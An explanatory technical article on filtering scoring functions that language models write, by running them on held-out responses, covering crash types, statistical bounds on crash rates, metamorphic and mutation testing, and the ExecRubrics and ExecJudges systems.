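# Filtering Scoring Functions Written by Language Models by Running Them on Held-Out Responses

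## How language models write scoring functions and how running them filters out bad ones

Language models now produce far more text than people can grade, so developers grade most of it by machine. They use the grades to compare models, choose training data and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts a model towards high-scoring answers. The usual grader is an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each response and scores it directly. A cheaper method calls a language model (the writer model) only once, to turn a requirement stated in words (the criterion) into a short program that checks whether a response meets it. This program, called a scoring function, takes a query and a response and returns a number or a yes/no verdict. It can score millions of responses without another model call.

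Some scoring functions written by language models have bugs that make them crash, hang or return nonsense on texts that the writer model never received. Pipelines therefore withhold some sample responses from the writer model, run every new function on these held-out responses, and discard the functions that fail. This step is called an execution filter, and the functions it keeps are its survivors. The filter is easy to apply because it needs only responses, which are plentiful, and no labels (trusted verdicts from a person or a reference grader), which are scarce. Without labels, however, it can show only that a function runs properly on those texts, not that its verdicts are correct.

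### Why evaluators replace judge calls with code

The plainest reason to use a scoring function instead of an LLM judge is money, because a function costs money only to write, not for each response it grades. If writing the function costs W and a judge costs c per response, the function becomes cheaper after W/c responses. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs for search results, where the grader must decide how well a document answers a query. Writing the programs for one topic with its system, ExecJudges, cost $0.17 to $0.49, and the programs became cheaper than a judge built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 after roughly 200 to 350 documents. The 350 figure is for collections of short passages, where writing the programs cost about $0.21 and the judge cost $0.60 per thousand judgments, so the judge is the cheaper option for grading fewer passages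 than that.

The cost gap widens on large jobs. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) paid about $7 for 80 programs to judge 20,000 pairs of responses, while GPT-4 labels for the same pairs cost an estimated $364. Their system, PAJAMA, was also faster, judging about 439 pairs a second on an ordinary processor, 47 times the rate of a 13-billion-parameter judge model with similar accuracy.

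A program without randomness also gives the same text the same score on every run, which an LLM judge does not guarantee. PAJAMA's programs score each response in a pair separately, so their order cannot affect the scores. When Huang and colleagues swapped the order of responses in pairs of equal quality, none of the programs' verdicts changed, but between 40% and 94% of the LLM judges' verdicts did.

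Finally, people can read a program. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), an early case for PAJAMA, emphasizes that practitioners can audit every line and add their own rules. To change a criterion, they edit the code and rerun it instead of paying for new model calls over the whole dataset. How much this helps in practice is less certain. Agichtein and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not measure how well people can read and check their programs.

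### What a scoring function looks like

The prompt to the writer model usually specifies the form of the function. In the prompt that Huang and colleagues print, the model is told to write a Python function that takes the query and the response as arguments and returns a single number in a reasonable range, such as 0 to 10, with higher numbers for better responses. The function may import only lightweight, common libraries. It must handle empty strings and very long inputs, and its scores should clearly separate good responses from bad ones.

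The scoring functions that language models write mostly match patterns in text. The median ExecJudges program has about 70 lines and bases most of its decisions on lists of terms and on regular expressions, which are compact patterns for finding text. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program searches for the organisation's name, then for a sentence that contains both a founding phrase and either 1865 or 1878. It returns yes/no answers to questions such as whether the passage is on the subject and whether it gives the exact answer. Programs that score less clearly defined qualities use similar methods. In *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026), the code that GPT-5.5 wrote to score arguments for cogency begins with lists of words such as "because" and "therefore".

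Other criteria suit code much better because they concern form. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, includes requests for a given number of bullet points. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes using IFEval's checks as a training reward. In one example, the query asks for at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words, and the response earns a reward of 1 if it meets both instructions and 0 otherwise.

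### How a scoring function can fail

The failures run from the obvious to the invisible:

- The function does not parse. The reply contains a syntax error, or prose in place of code, or half a program because the reply broke off early, as happened on six Covid topics in the experiments of Agichtein and colleagues.
- It crashes on some responses. An empty text will do it, or a missing number, or a request for the first element of an empty list.
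- It times out. With a badly nested regular expression, the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text, so a function that finishes at once on a paragraph may hang on an essay.
- It returns the wrong type or a value outside the range: a string, nothing at all, or 12 on a scale from 0 to 10. Python makes this easy to overlook, because `True` also counts as the integer 1 and passes a careless test for numbers.
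- It gives the same verdict for everything. This is common enough that *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written programs that check the work of AI agents, keeps a separate count of programs that fail every test case of their task.
- It overfits the examples in the prompt, and checks for their wording instead of the criterion. When ExecJudges adds labelled passages to its prompt, it adds an instruction to write general rules and not to "single out these passages by their wording".
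- It runs well and judges wrongly.

That last failure causes no error when the program runs. Agichtein and colleagues give an example for the query "what is cold bridging". One passage explains that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that is not insulation, as if across a bridge. A human assessor graded it 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Every program searched for the phrase "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", found none of them, and graded the passage 0. No program crashed, and every output had the right type.

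Checkers for simple formal criteria can also be wrong. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports an IFEval test case that requires the character "#" at least four times, with a checker that could count only the letters a to z. *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark of instruction-following in Brazilian Portuguese, includes a manual audit of 100 automatic verdicts. The human annotator disagreed with eight, and in all eight the checker had rejected a good response. Five came from the bullet-list checker, where the randomly drawn minimum number of items was higher than the number in the response.

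Audits of rule-based answer checkers mostly find correct answers being rejected, whoever wrote the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected for differences in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, so the pattern depends on what the checker compares.

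### Two meanings of "generalisable"

People who call a scoring function generalisable may mean that it runs on responses its writer never saw, or that it judges those responses correctly. Different quantities measure the two. The crash rate is the share of responses, from a given source, on which the function raises an error, times out or returns an unusable value. Verdict accuracy is the share of responses on which the function's verdict matches the label. An unusable output matches no label, so the two obey a simple inequality:

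verdict accuracy ≤ 1 − crash rate

A function that crashes on 30% of responses can be right on at most 70% of them. But a function that never crashes can have any verdict accuracy from 0 to 1. For example, a function that consists of the single line `return True` never crashes, and its accuracy equals the share of good responses in the sample.

In *VerifierBench*, programs written by the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Code gave valid outputs 97.3% of the time, but their verdicts were often wrong. Of the 1,566 test cases that deserved a pass, the programs passed 751, failed 750 and returned nothing usable on 65, which is about as accurate as random guessing. An execution filter can catch the 65 unusable results, but catching the 750 wrong verdicts requires labels or a person who reads the code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used human review in *CCTU*, a benchmark of tool use with 200 test cases.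 Students inspected the model-written checking code and revised it until two students in a row found no fault. That is feasible for 200 cases but hard to imagine for a pipeline that writes thousands of functions.

### The filter step by step

Pipelines differ in the details, but a complete execution filter comes down to this:

1. Split the sample responses at random into a shown set and a held-out set. Only the shown set may appear in the writer model's prompt.
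2. Ask the writer model for a function and load it. If it does not load, go to step 7.
3. Run the function on every held-out response in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the network or to files, with limits on time and memory.
4. Record every error and timeout, and every output of the wrong type or outside the range.
5. Run the function again in a fresh process and compare the outputs.
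6. Check that the outputs vary from response to response.
7. Keep the function if it passed every check. Otherwise send the error to the writer model for repair and test the new version on held-out responses that played no part in the repair. After a set number of attempts, discard the function.

The sandbox matters because nobody has read the code before it runs. ExecJudges blocks access to the network, files and subprocesses, and limits each program to 4 GB of memory. On its smaller collections, it also limits each program to 300 seconds for all the documents of a topic. The fresh process in step 5 catches functions whose scores depend on the order of a set, which Python may change each time the interpreter starts. For example, a function that takes the "first" word of a set can give the same response two different scores.

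The check on variation needs more care than the others. If every held-out response violates the criterion, a perfect function returns "no" every time and the filter discards it. The held-out set must therefore contain both good and bad responses, and ensuring this takes a little knowledge of the right verdicts. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checking programs for agent tasks, uses such knowledge explicitly. After generation, a probe runs each program and classifies the result as usable, crash, not determinable, or "no signal", meaning that the program passed a candidate known to be wrong. A repair stage follows. The probe's depth depends on the task, and on one benchmark it only confirms that the file exists and loads.

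*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system that runs similar checks on model-written reward code for simulated robots. The system checks that each function runs successfully and that its output has the correct shape and type, and it sends functions that fail back to the model that wrote them.

A scoring function can also crash because of a bug in the code that runs it. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of software written by AI agents, the test harness called every model-written test without arguments, so tests that expected arguments failed on every program, including the reference implementation. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. A sensible precaution is to run a few hand-written functions, known to be correct, through the filter before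 relying on it.

If a pipeline discards the only scoring function for a criterion, it must either ignore that criterion or pay for an LLM judge to score it. For this reason, *Veritas* counts a missing program as an error in its main score. Most pipelines therefore try to repair a function before discarding it, but any samples used to guide the repair are no longer held out.

### Why a repaired function needs fresh samples

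A response is no longer held out once the writer model has received an error message from running its scoring function on that response. The model can fix the general fault, or it can just add a line that handles that one response. Both versions pass when the filter reruns them on the same responses, so only responses that played no part in the repair can distinguish them. A pipeline that allows two rounds of repair therefore needs three batches of held-out responses, or a final batch that it uses only once.

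Agichtein and colleagues measured this effect for wrong grades instead of crashes. They had the writer model revise each program using its errors on 16 labelled passages. The error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement with the human assessors on the remaining passages barely changed. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level) changed by +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 in three collections. The 16 passages alone would have suggested that the revision removed more than half of the errors. Crashes are probably easier to repair in a general way than misjudgments, because an error message identifies the faulty line, but fixing them on one sample likewise doesn't show that the program will run on other responses.

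### Which responses to hold out

The held-out set should contain the kinds of text that break programs, because running a function only reveals crashes on the inputs it is given. Most importantly, the set should include responses from several models, because models differ in length, layout and phrasing, and because the models under evaluation change. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% once a stronger model was writing them. The set should also include empty texts, which the ExecJudges prompt requires the function to handle without raising an error. Refusals are useful because they lack the structure that a function is written to find. Word lists, and sometimes letter patterns, fail on responses in other languages. The set should also include oddly formatted responses, such as those with unusual bullet marks, tables, blank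 lines in unexpected places, code blocks, or a single line of ten thousand words.

A held-out set assembled to cause crashes, with cases such as empty texts, is good for finding them but poor for estimating how often they will happen, because such cases are rare in real traffic. It helps to keep a separate set drawn at random from the responses the function will actually score. Only the random set gives a crash rate that applies to later use, and even then, a function that runs without crashing on a few dozen responses could still have a true crash rate of several percent.

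The held-out set must also exclude near-copies of the responses shown to the language model, because a function that only matches the wording of those responses will appear to work on the copies too.

### Five functions for "exactly three bullet points"

Suppose the criterion is that a response contains exactly three bullet points. The writer model receives two shown responses to a question about sleep. Both use "-" as the bullet mark, and every bullet begins with the word "Tip". One response has three bullets and the other has two. The writer model produces five functions:

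```python
import re

def a(query, response):
    bullets = re.findall(r"^[-*•] ", response, re.M)
    first = bullets[0]
    return bullets.count(first) == 3

def b(query, response):
    try:
        lines = response.split("\n")
        return sum(line[0] in "-*•" for line in lines) == 3
    except Exception:
        return False

def c(query, response):
    return response.count("Tip") == 3

def d(query, response):
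    return len(re.findall(r"^[-*•] ", response, re.M)) >= 0

def e(query, response):
    return len(re.findall(r"^[-*] ", response, re.M)) == 3
```

Every function except `d` returns the right verdict on both shown responses. The filter then runs all five functions on six held-out responses: three "-" bullets; an opening sentence followed by a blank line and three "*" bullets; three "•" bullets in Spanish; four "-" bullets; a one-line refusal; and an empty text. None contains the word "Tip".

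| | Three "-" | Blank line, three "*" | Three "•", Spanish | Four "-" | Refusal | Empty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | |
| `a` | yes | yes | yes | no | error | error | out at the error check |
| `b` | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | survives, wrong once |
| `c` | no | no | no | no | no | no | out at the variation check |
| `d` | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | out at the variation check |
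| `e` | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | survives, wrong once |

All five functions load, and the checks on time, type, range and repeatability remove none of them. The two functions that pass the whole filter are both wrong, and the filter discards the best of the five, function `a`. That function crashes when a response has no bullets, because it asks for the first element of an empty list, but it gives the right verdict on every other response. Adding a line that returns `False` when the list is empty would make it right on all six. A filter that tries to repair a function before discarding it would probably end up with that version, and should then test it on a new refusal and some other text without bullets.

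Function `b` has a similar bug in a place where it does more harm. It reads the first character of every line, which raises an exception on a blank line, and the `except` clause turns that exception into a "no". It still classifies the refusal correctly and, by luck, the empty text. But it rejects any list that has a blank line above it, and many models lay out their lists that way. Writer models can be expected to produce such code, because the prompt in Huang and colleagues calls for error handling "so the function never crashes". This is reasonable in a long scoring run, where one bad text should not stop the job, but in a filter it hides the exceptions that the filter is meant to detect. Python's tracing tools can report an exception even when the code catches it, so the sandbox can log exceptions raised inside the function. For `b`, the log would show exceptions on two of the six responses.

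Function `c` shows why it helps to test on held-out responses. It counts a word from the shown examples, so it looked perfect on those, but it returns "no" for every new response. Its removal still depended partly on luck, because if one held-out response had contained "Tip" three times, the outputs would have varied and `c` would have passed the filter.

Logs would not reveal the fault in `e`, because it runs exactly as a correct function would and fails only because its pattern leaves out "•". Generated code can contain rules this narrow. For example, a check printed in *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) finds the bullets by splitting the text at the first asterisk. This is right for its query, which specifies asterisks as bullets, but would be wrong here. To catch `e`, someone has to supply the label for the Spanish response. The verdict accuracy of `e` also depends heavily on which model wrote the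 responses. It makes no mistakes of this kind if the model always writes "-", but it rejects every good response if the model always writes "•". If all the held-out responses had come from the second model, `e` would have returned "no" each time, and the variation check would have removed it along with `c` and `d`.

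## What a clean run on held-out responses proves

Six held-out responses exposed the bug in function `a` in the bullet-point example, but such a small sample can easily miss rarer bugs. A function that crashes on one response in ten has a 53% chance of completing six runs without an error. Elementary probability gives the number of clean runs needed to show that crashes are rare, but no number of clean runs can establish that the function's verdicts are right.

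### The bound for one function

Let p be a function's crash rate on some source of responses, and let the filter draw n responses independently from that source. Each run succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the function passes all n runs with probability

(1 − p)^n

A clean record is therefore unlikely if p is large. The usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives a 95% upper bound:

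p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks that article's main example, in which an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. The clean record is weak evidence about which agent is safer, since the old agent would also cause no serious reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time.

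For a scoring function, the numbers come out as follows:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the crash rate | 3/n | Chance of passing with a 5% crash rate | Chance of passing with a 1% crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | under 0.001% | 5% |

Engineers of safety-critical software use the same formula with stricter targets. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor. For testers to be 99% confident that it fails on at most one demand in a thousand, it must handle 4,603 demands in a row without a failure. A pipeline can run a scoring function that many times because each run usually takes a fraction of a second, but it also needs that many sample responses.

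### Why the bound makes a poor estimate

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on a function's crash rate is 13.9%, but this is a limit rather than an estimate. Estimating the rate requires a prior, which is a belief, held before running the function, about how often such functions crash. Suppose records from earlier batches show that 90% of a writer model's functions never crash and the other 10% each crash on 5% of responses. A function from that model that passes 20 runs then has a 3.8% chance of being faulty and an expected crash rate of about 0.2%.

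Winkler and colleagues do the same for the contrast agent. They centre the prior on the old agent's risk and allow a 5% chance that the new one is more than five times as dangerous. With the 167 clean cases, this gives an upper bound of 0.11% and an expected risk of 0.022%. They answer the objection that such a prior is subjective by arguing that supposedly neutral priors give very different results when the count is zero. After 20 clean trials, the upper bound ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which neutral prior the analyst picks.

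Using the bound as an estimate can also mislead. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) discuss the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculate that she had a 1.7% chance of having the disorder if the false-positive rate was the rule-of-three bound, but a 5.3% chance if it was the expected rate, which Winkler and colleagues put at 1 in 14,000. Using the cautious figure for the test's error rate made the child's risk look smaller. For a filter, the bound suits the decision to keep or discard a function, but a budget for the LLM judge calls that will replace missing scores should use the expected crash rate.

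Suppose a function crashes, the writer model fixes it, and the pipeline repeats the test on fresh responses. Littlewood and Wright object to this practice in their own field, because an early failure is evidence against the whole program, and because a program that is tested repeatedly will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything. Their rule counts the failure against the repaired version, which then needs more consecutive successes if the failure came early and fewer if it came late. To establish with 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 5%, a first version needs 59 runs without a crash. If it crashes on the tenth response, the classical version of the rule raises the total to 93, so the repaired function needs 83 more runs without a crash. This assumes that the repair did not introduce a worse bug.

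### Filtering many functions at once

Suppose a writer model produces 100 functions that each crash on 5% of responses. About 36 of them will complete 20 runs without crashing, though they are exactly as faulty as the 64 that the filter discards. After 100 runs, the expected number of survivors is 0.6. The 95% bound for a single function gives little protection here because it applies to a function chosen before the test, whereas the filter tests 100 functions and keeps those that happened not to crash.

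Deriving a bound that covers every survivor at once takes three steps. Let M be the number of functions, e the highest acceptable crash rate, and d the acceptable risk that some survivor's crash rate exceeds e.

1. A function with a crash rate above e passes n independent runs with a probability below (1 − e)^n, which is at most exp(−en).
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The chance that any such function survives is therefore at most M × exp(−en).
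3. Setting this equal to d and solving for n gives n = ln(M/d)/e.

For 1,000 functions, a crash rate of at most 1% and a 5% risk of error, 991 responses are enough. One function needs 300 responses and a million functions need 1,682, so n grows slowly with M, but halving e doubles it. Step 2 holds even if the functions share bugs, so the same 991 responses can test all of them. The functions must not depend on those responses, however, so a repaired function needs a fresh set.

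Kanade (2017), in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*, proves a formula of the same form for learning from labelled examples. A rule passes if it matches every label, and Kanade concludes that a passing rule has a low error rate. An execution filter instead checks that a scoring function does not crash, so the same proof bounds only its crash rate.

Small crash rates compound when a pipeline combines several functions that passed the filter. If 20 functions score each response and each crashes on 1% of them independently, about 18% of responses will lack at least one score. Dijkstra (1970) made the same point in *Notes on Structured Programming*, arguing that a program built from N parts, each correct with probability p, is correct with probability roughly p^N.

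### When the sample no longer matches the job

The bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the held-out responses come from the same source as the responses the function will later score. Littlewood and Wright needed both assumptions for the reactor software, and they also had to assume that the testers could tell whether each run had succeeded. Testers can easily tell whether a scoring function crashed, but the main difficulty in testing its verdicts is telling whether they are correct.

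Independence fails more often than people notice. Suppose the 300 held-out responses are ten answers to each of 30 prompts, and a bug depends only on the prompt. The filter has then run only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%.

A change of source can do more damage:

- A new model. Suppose a function crashes on any response that contains a table. If the old models put tables in 0.5% of their responses, the function passes 100 runs 61% of the time. If a new model puts them in 40% of its responses, the function crashes on 40%. The bound of 2.95% was right for the old source and is useless for the new one.
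- A new language. A function that divides by the number of words in the Latin alphabet runs well on English and French, and stops with a division by zero on a response entirely in Japanese script.
- A new prompt. If the prompt starts to ask for one-sentence answers, a function that computes the standard deviation of sentence lengths may crash every time, because Python's `statistics.stdev` needs at least two values.

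A scoring function that runs cleanly on the sample could still crash on every response of a kind that the sample lacks. The remedy is to rerun the filter on fresh responses whenever the source of responses changes.

Some jobs avoid the problem because the texts to be graded already exist. In ExecJudges, Agichtein and colleagues put five unlabelled passages from the topic's document pool in the writer model's prompt to illustrate the format. Even if the pipeline had held these passages out, five clean runs would only put an upper bound of 45% on the crash rate. But a program that will grade one fixed pool can run on the whole pool while the pipeline counts the errors. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, testing every possible input proves a program correct on those inputs.

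Few programs can be tested on every possible input. Dijkstra calculated that trying every pair of numbers on a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers would take more than 10,000 years. With this in mind, he remarked that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...", and concluded that anyone who wants certainty must examine a program's structure. A scoring function has even more possible inputs, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 different texts of twenty words. But examining its structure is often practical if the function is short. For example, a person who checks that every division has a guard against zero can rule out division by zero on all texts, including those that nobody sampled.

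### A function and its exact opposite crash on the same responses

Even with a perfect and endless sample, the filter cannot establish that a function's verdicts are right. For any yes/no scoring function f, let g be the function that runs f, swaps "yes" and "no", and returns anything else unchanged. On every response, g raises an error, hangs, or returns a usable verdict exactly when f does. The two functions therefore have identical crash records on every possible sample, so a filter that records only crashes must keep both or discard both, even though their verdicts are opposite.

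The filter's other checks can't distinguish f from g either. Both functions return the same type. If one gives the same verdicts when rerun, so does the other, and if one gives every response the same verdict, so does the other. The same argument applies to numerical scores. On a scale from 0 to 10, the function 10 − f crashes where f crashes and ranks the responses in reverse.

If f has crash rate c and verdict accuracy a, then g has verdict accuracy 1 − c − a. The two accuracies add up to 1 − c, so at least one of the functions is right on no more than half of the responses. Therefore, no set of checks that treats "yes" and "no" alike can guarantee that every function it would keep is right more than half the time, however many responses it uses.

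A writer model can easily reverse a function's verdicts by mistake. For the criterion "the response does not mention a competitor", it may produce a function that searches correctly for competitors' names but returns `True` when it finds one. The missing `not` makes every verdict wrong.

In software testing, this limit is part of the oracle problem, which is how to tell a program's correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call crash detection an implicit oracle. It requires no knowledge of what a program is for, so it works on nearly any program but can't show whether a given program does its job. They call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, so crash detection is close to complete but far from sound.

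If the pipeline knows that about 80% of the held-out responses are good, it can discard a function that approves only 20%, as an accurate function would if its verdicts were reversed. This check can't detect reversed verdicts when good and bad responses are equally common, and it never catches a function that approves the right number of responses but chooses the wrong ones.

### How far survival is evidence of correctness

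Survivors may still be correct more often than functions in general, if wrong functions crash more often than correct ones. Suppose 70% of a writer model's functions are correct. During the filter's runs, 10% of the correct functions crash at least once, and so do 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 functions, 63 correct and 21 wrong ones survive. By Bayes' rule, the share of correct functions among the survivors is

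(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.63 / 0.84 = 75%

The filter has discarded 16 functions, seven of them correct, and raised the share of correct ones from 70% to 75%. If correct and wrong functions crash equally often, the share stays at 70%. If the rates are reversed, so that 30% of correct functions crash and 10% of wrong ones do, it falls to 64%. It is quite possible that correct functions crash more often, because a function that examines a response in detail has more places to fail than one that looks for a single word.

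Longer runs do not necessarily help. If the 63 correct and 21 wrong survivors never crash, a million more responses will leave the share of correct functions at 75%. A clean run also becomes weaker evidence as models write more robust code. If correct functions crash 2% of the time and wrong ones 4%, filtering raises the share of correct functions only from 70% to 70.4%. The programs in *VerifierBench* are already close to this case, since they seldom fail to run but judge no better than chance.

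If 70% of the functions are correct before filtering, the filter would need to catch 88% of the wrong ones, without rejecting any correct ones, for 95% of the survivors to be correct. Checking for crashes alone is unlikely to catch that many, so a pipeline without labels needs tests that use some knowledge of the criterion.

### Edits that should not change the verdict

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. The tester changes the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. For example, it is hard to check whether a route through a large network is the shortest one. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug.

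New tests can be built from old ones that the program passed, on the assumption that bugs remain. In one example, a faulty search program looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. The follow-up tests search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program finds neither.

To test a scoring function, the method edits a response without changing whether it meets the criterion. Suppose the criterion is that the response advises the user to see a doctor, and the function searches for the phrase "see a doctor". If an edit changes the phrase to "consult a physician", the verdict switches from "yes" to "no" when it should stay the same. At least one verdict must be wrong, so the pipeline detects an error without a label for either response.

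Checking that a function's verdict stays the same after harmless edits to a response does not catch consistent errors. A function that always returns "yes" passes, and so does one that always returns the opposite of the correct verdict. Someone must also think of the edits and be sure that they are harmless. Changing capital letters is harmless when the criterion concerns medical advice, but not when it is "the title is in capitals". Barr and colleagues call the automatic discovery of such relations between edits and expected results the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

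### Edits that should reverse the verdict

The opposite kind of edit damages a good response or fixes a bad one, so the scoring function's verdict should change. This resembles mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward proposed in 1978. A tester plants small faults in a program and runs the program's tests on each faulty copy, called a mutant. The share of mutants the tests catch, called the mutation score, measures how good the tests are. *Improving The Effectiveness of Automatically Generated Test Suites Using Metamorphic Testing* (2020) reports that mutation scores on four classes of code were higher when metamorphic tests were added to automatically generated ones. A scoring function tests responses instead of programs, so the natural mutants are damaged responses.

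If the test only requires the verdict to change when the medical advice is deleted, a correct function passes by going from "yes" to "no", but a function that always gives the opposite verdict also passes by going from "no" to "yes". To catch the second function, the test must specify the correct verdict for each text. For example, a cake recipe does not advise anyone to see a doctor, so the verdict must be "no". After the tester adds "You should see a doctor about this", it must be "yes". These verdicts are labels, but they take almost no effort to produce because they follow from how the tester built the texts.

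The table shows which faulty functions each test removes for the criterion about seeing a doctor:

| Test | Always "yes" | Exact opposite of a correct function | Searches only for "see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes | passes | passes | passes |
| Verdicts vary | removed | passes | passes |
| "Consult a physician" must not change the verdict | passes | passes | removed |
| Deleting the advice must change the verdict | removed | passes | passes |
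| Adding the advice to a recipe must turn "no" into "yes" | removed | removed | passes |

In this example, a pipeline needs both the rewording test and the recipe test to remove all three. Even together, they cover only the wordings the tester thought of. A function that searches for "see a doctor" and "consult a physician" passes every test in the table but still rejects a response containing "get this checked at a clinic". The risk grows if the same language model writes the functions and the edits, because it may overlook the same phrasings in both. An edit can also fail to make the intended change, for example when it deletes one sentence of medical advice but leaves another further down. Some criteria, such as "the argument is convincing", have no simple edit that reliably reverses them.

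### Random inputs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. It takes little effort and finds bugs that ordinary responses rarely trigger, such as a failure on an unmatched bracket or a text without spaces. But random inputs seldom reach code that runs only after an earlier check succeeds. Suppose a function looks for "Summary:" and then parses the date after it. Random printable characters have about a 1 in 6.6 quadrillion chance of spelling that eight-character string at any given position, so the code that parses the date almost never runs. Barr and colleagues describe this weakness and report attempts to overcome it with realistic strings from web pages. For scoring functions, real responses are a better starting point. A tester can cut them off halfway, shuffle their lines, join two together, or replace their dates with impossible ones.

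Random inputs, like any texts chosen to cause crashes, do not show how often a function will crash in use. They also show little about correctness, except that a function is suspect if it approves random letters, which almost never meet a criterion that requires particular content. This check catches some functions that reverse their verdicts, but not one that rejects everything.

Another test that needs no labels is to request several functions for the same criterion and compare their verdicts. Barr and colleagues trace the idea to Davis and Weyuker, who called an independently written second version of a program a pseudo-oracle. If the verdicts differ, at least one function is wrong, but agreement proves much less because the functions may share a mistake, as the ExecJudges programs did for "cold bridging".

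### What the filter throws away

A strict filter discards many good functions. Suppose the pipeline uses 991 responses to make sure that no survivor among 1,000 functions crashes on more than 1% of responses. A function that crashes on only 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 63% chance of crashing at least once in 991 runs and being discarded. Using a larger sample and permitting a few crashes can keep more of the good functions. For a single function, no crashes in 59 runs and at most one crash in 93 runs both give 95% confidence that the crash rate is at most 5%. A function that crashes on 1% of responses passes the first test 55% of the time and the second 76% of the time. If the pipeline keeps such a function, it needs a rule for handling crashes in use. Ignoring the function's score for that response is safer than counting the crash as a "no", which would fail the response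 because of a bug in the function.

Losing a function matters little if another one covers the same criterion. But when every function for a criterion fails the filter, the pipeline loses that criterion, and this happens more often to harder criteria. Suppose the writer model makes three independent attempts at each criterion. For a simple formal criterion, such as a word limit, each attempt may pass 90% of the time, so the pipeline loses one such criterion in a thousand. For a harder one, such as whether the answer deals with the user's main objection, each attempt may pass only 30% of the time, so the pipeline loses 34% of such criteria. The real losses are probably higher, because a model that makes a mistake once tends to make it again.

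After filtering, the remaining criteria can rank responses differently from the full list, even if every surviving function is correct. For example, a list might have two formal criteria and two about content. Response A meets both content criteria and one formal one, while response B meets only the two formal ones. On the full list, A wins by three to two. If the functions for both content criteria fail the filter, B wins by two to one. This change can't be detected from the crash rates or verdict accuracy of individual functions, so a pipeline should also record which criteria it has dropped and send the important ones to an LLM judge.

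## ExecRubrics and ExecJudges: scoring programs tested on sample texts

ExecRubrics and ExecJudges, two 2026 systems with three researchers in common, replace an LLM judge with code. ExecRubrics, from August, turns general criteria such as clarity into functions that score every response in a dataset. ExecJudges, from November, writes new programs for each search query and runs them on sample passages before using them, which makes it the closest published match to a plain execution filter. Agichtein and colleagues also compared ExecJudges' grades with those of human assessors, a rare measurement of how well functions score passages after passing such a filter.

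### One function for each criterion

ExecRubrics starts from a short list of criteria, each with a one-sentence definition. A writer model translates every definition into a Python function, once for the whole dataset. The score of a response y to a query x is then

score(x, y) = Σ pᵢ fᵢ(x, y) / Σ pᵢ mᵢ

where fᵢ is the function for criterion i, pᵢ is the number of points the criterion carries, and mᵢ is the highest score the function can return. The lower sum leaves out criteria with negative points, which are penalties. In the experiments every pᵢ was 1, so the score was simply the total over the highest possible total.

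Dhole and colleagues tested the functions on pairs of responses, one better than the other. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scored higher, and counted ties as errors. They used 255 pairs from HealthBench (medical questions), 94 from ArgQuality (written arguments) and 300 from HelpSteer (general requests). Three language models each wrote three versions of the functions: one without text-processing tools, one with the libraries NLTK and spaCy, and one with a wider set of tools, such as readability formulas and a detector of medical warning signs.

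| Method | HealthBench | ArgQuality | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 compares the responses directly | 64% | 90% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B judges each criterion in words | 52% | 76% | 62% |
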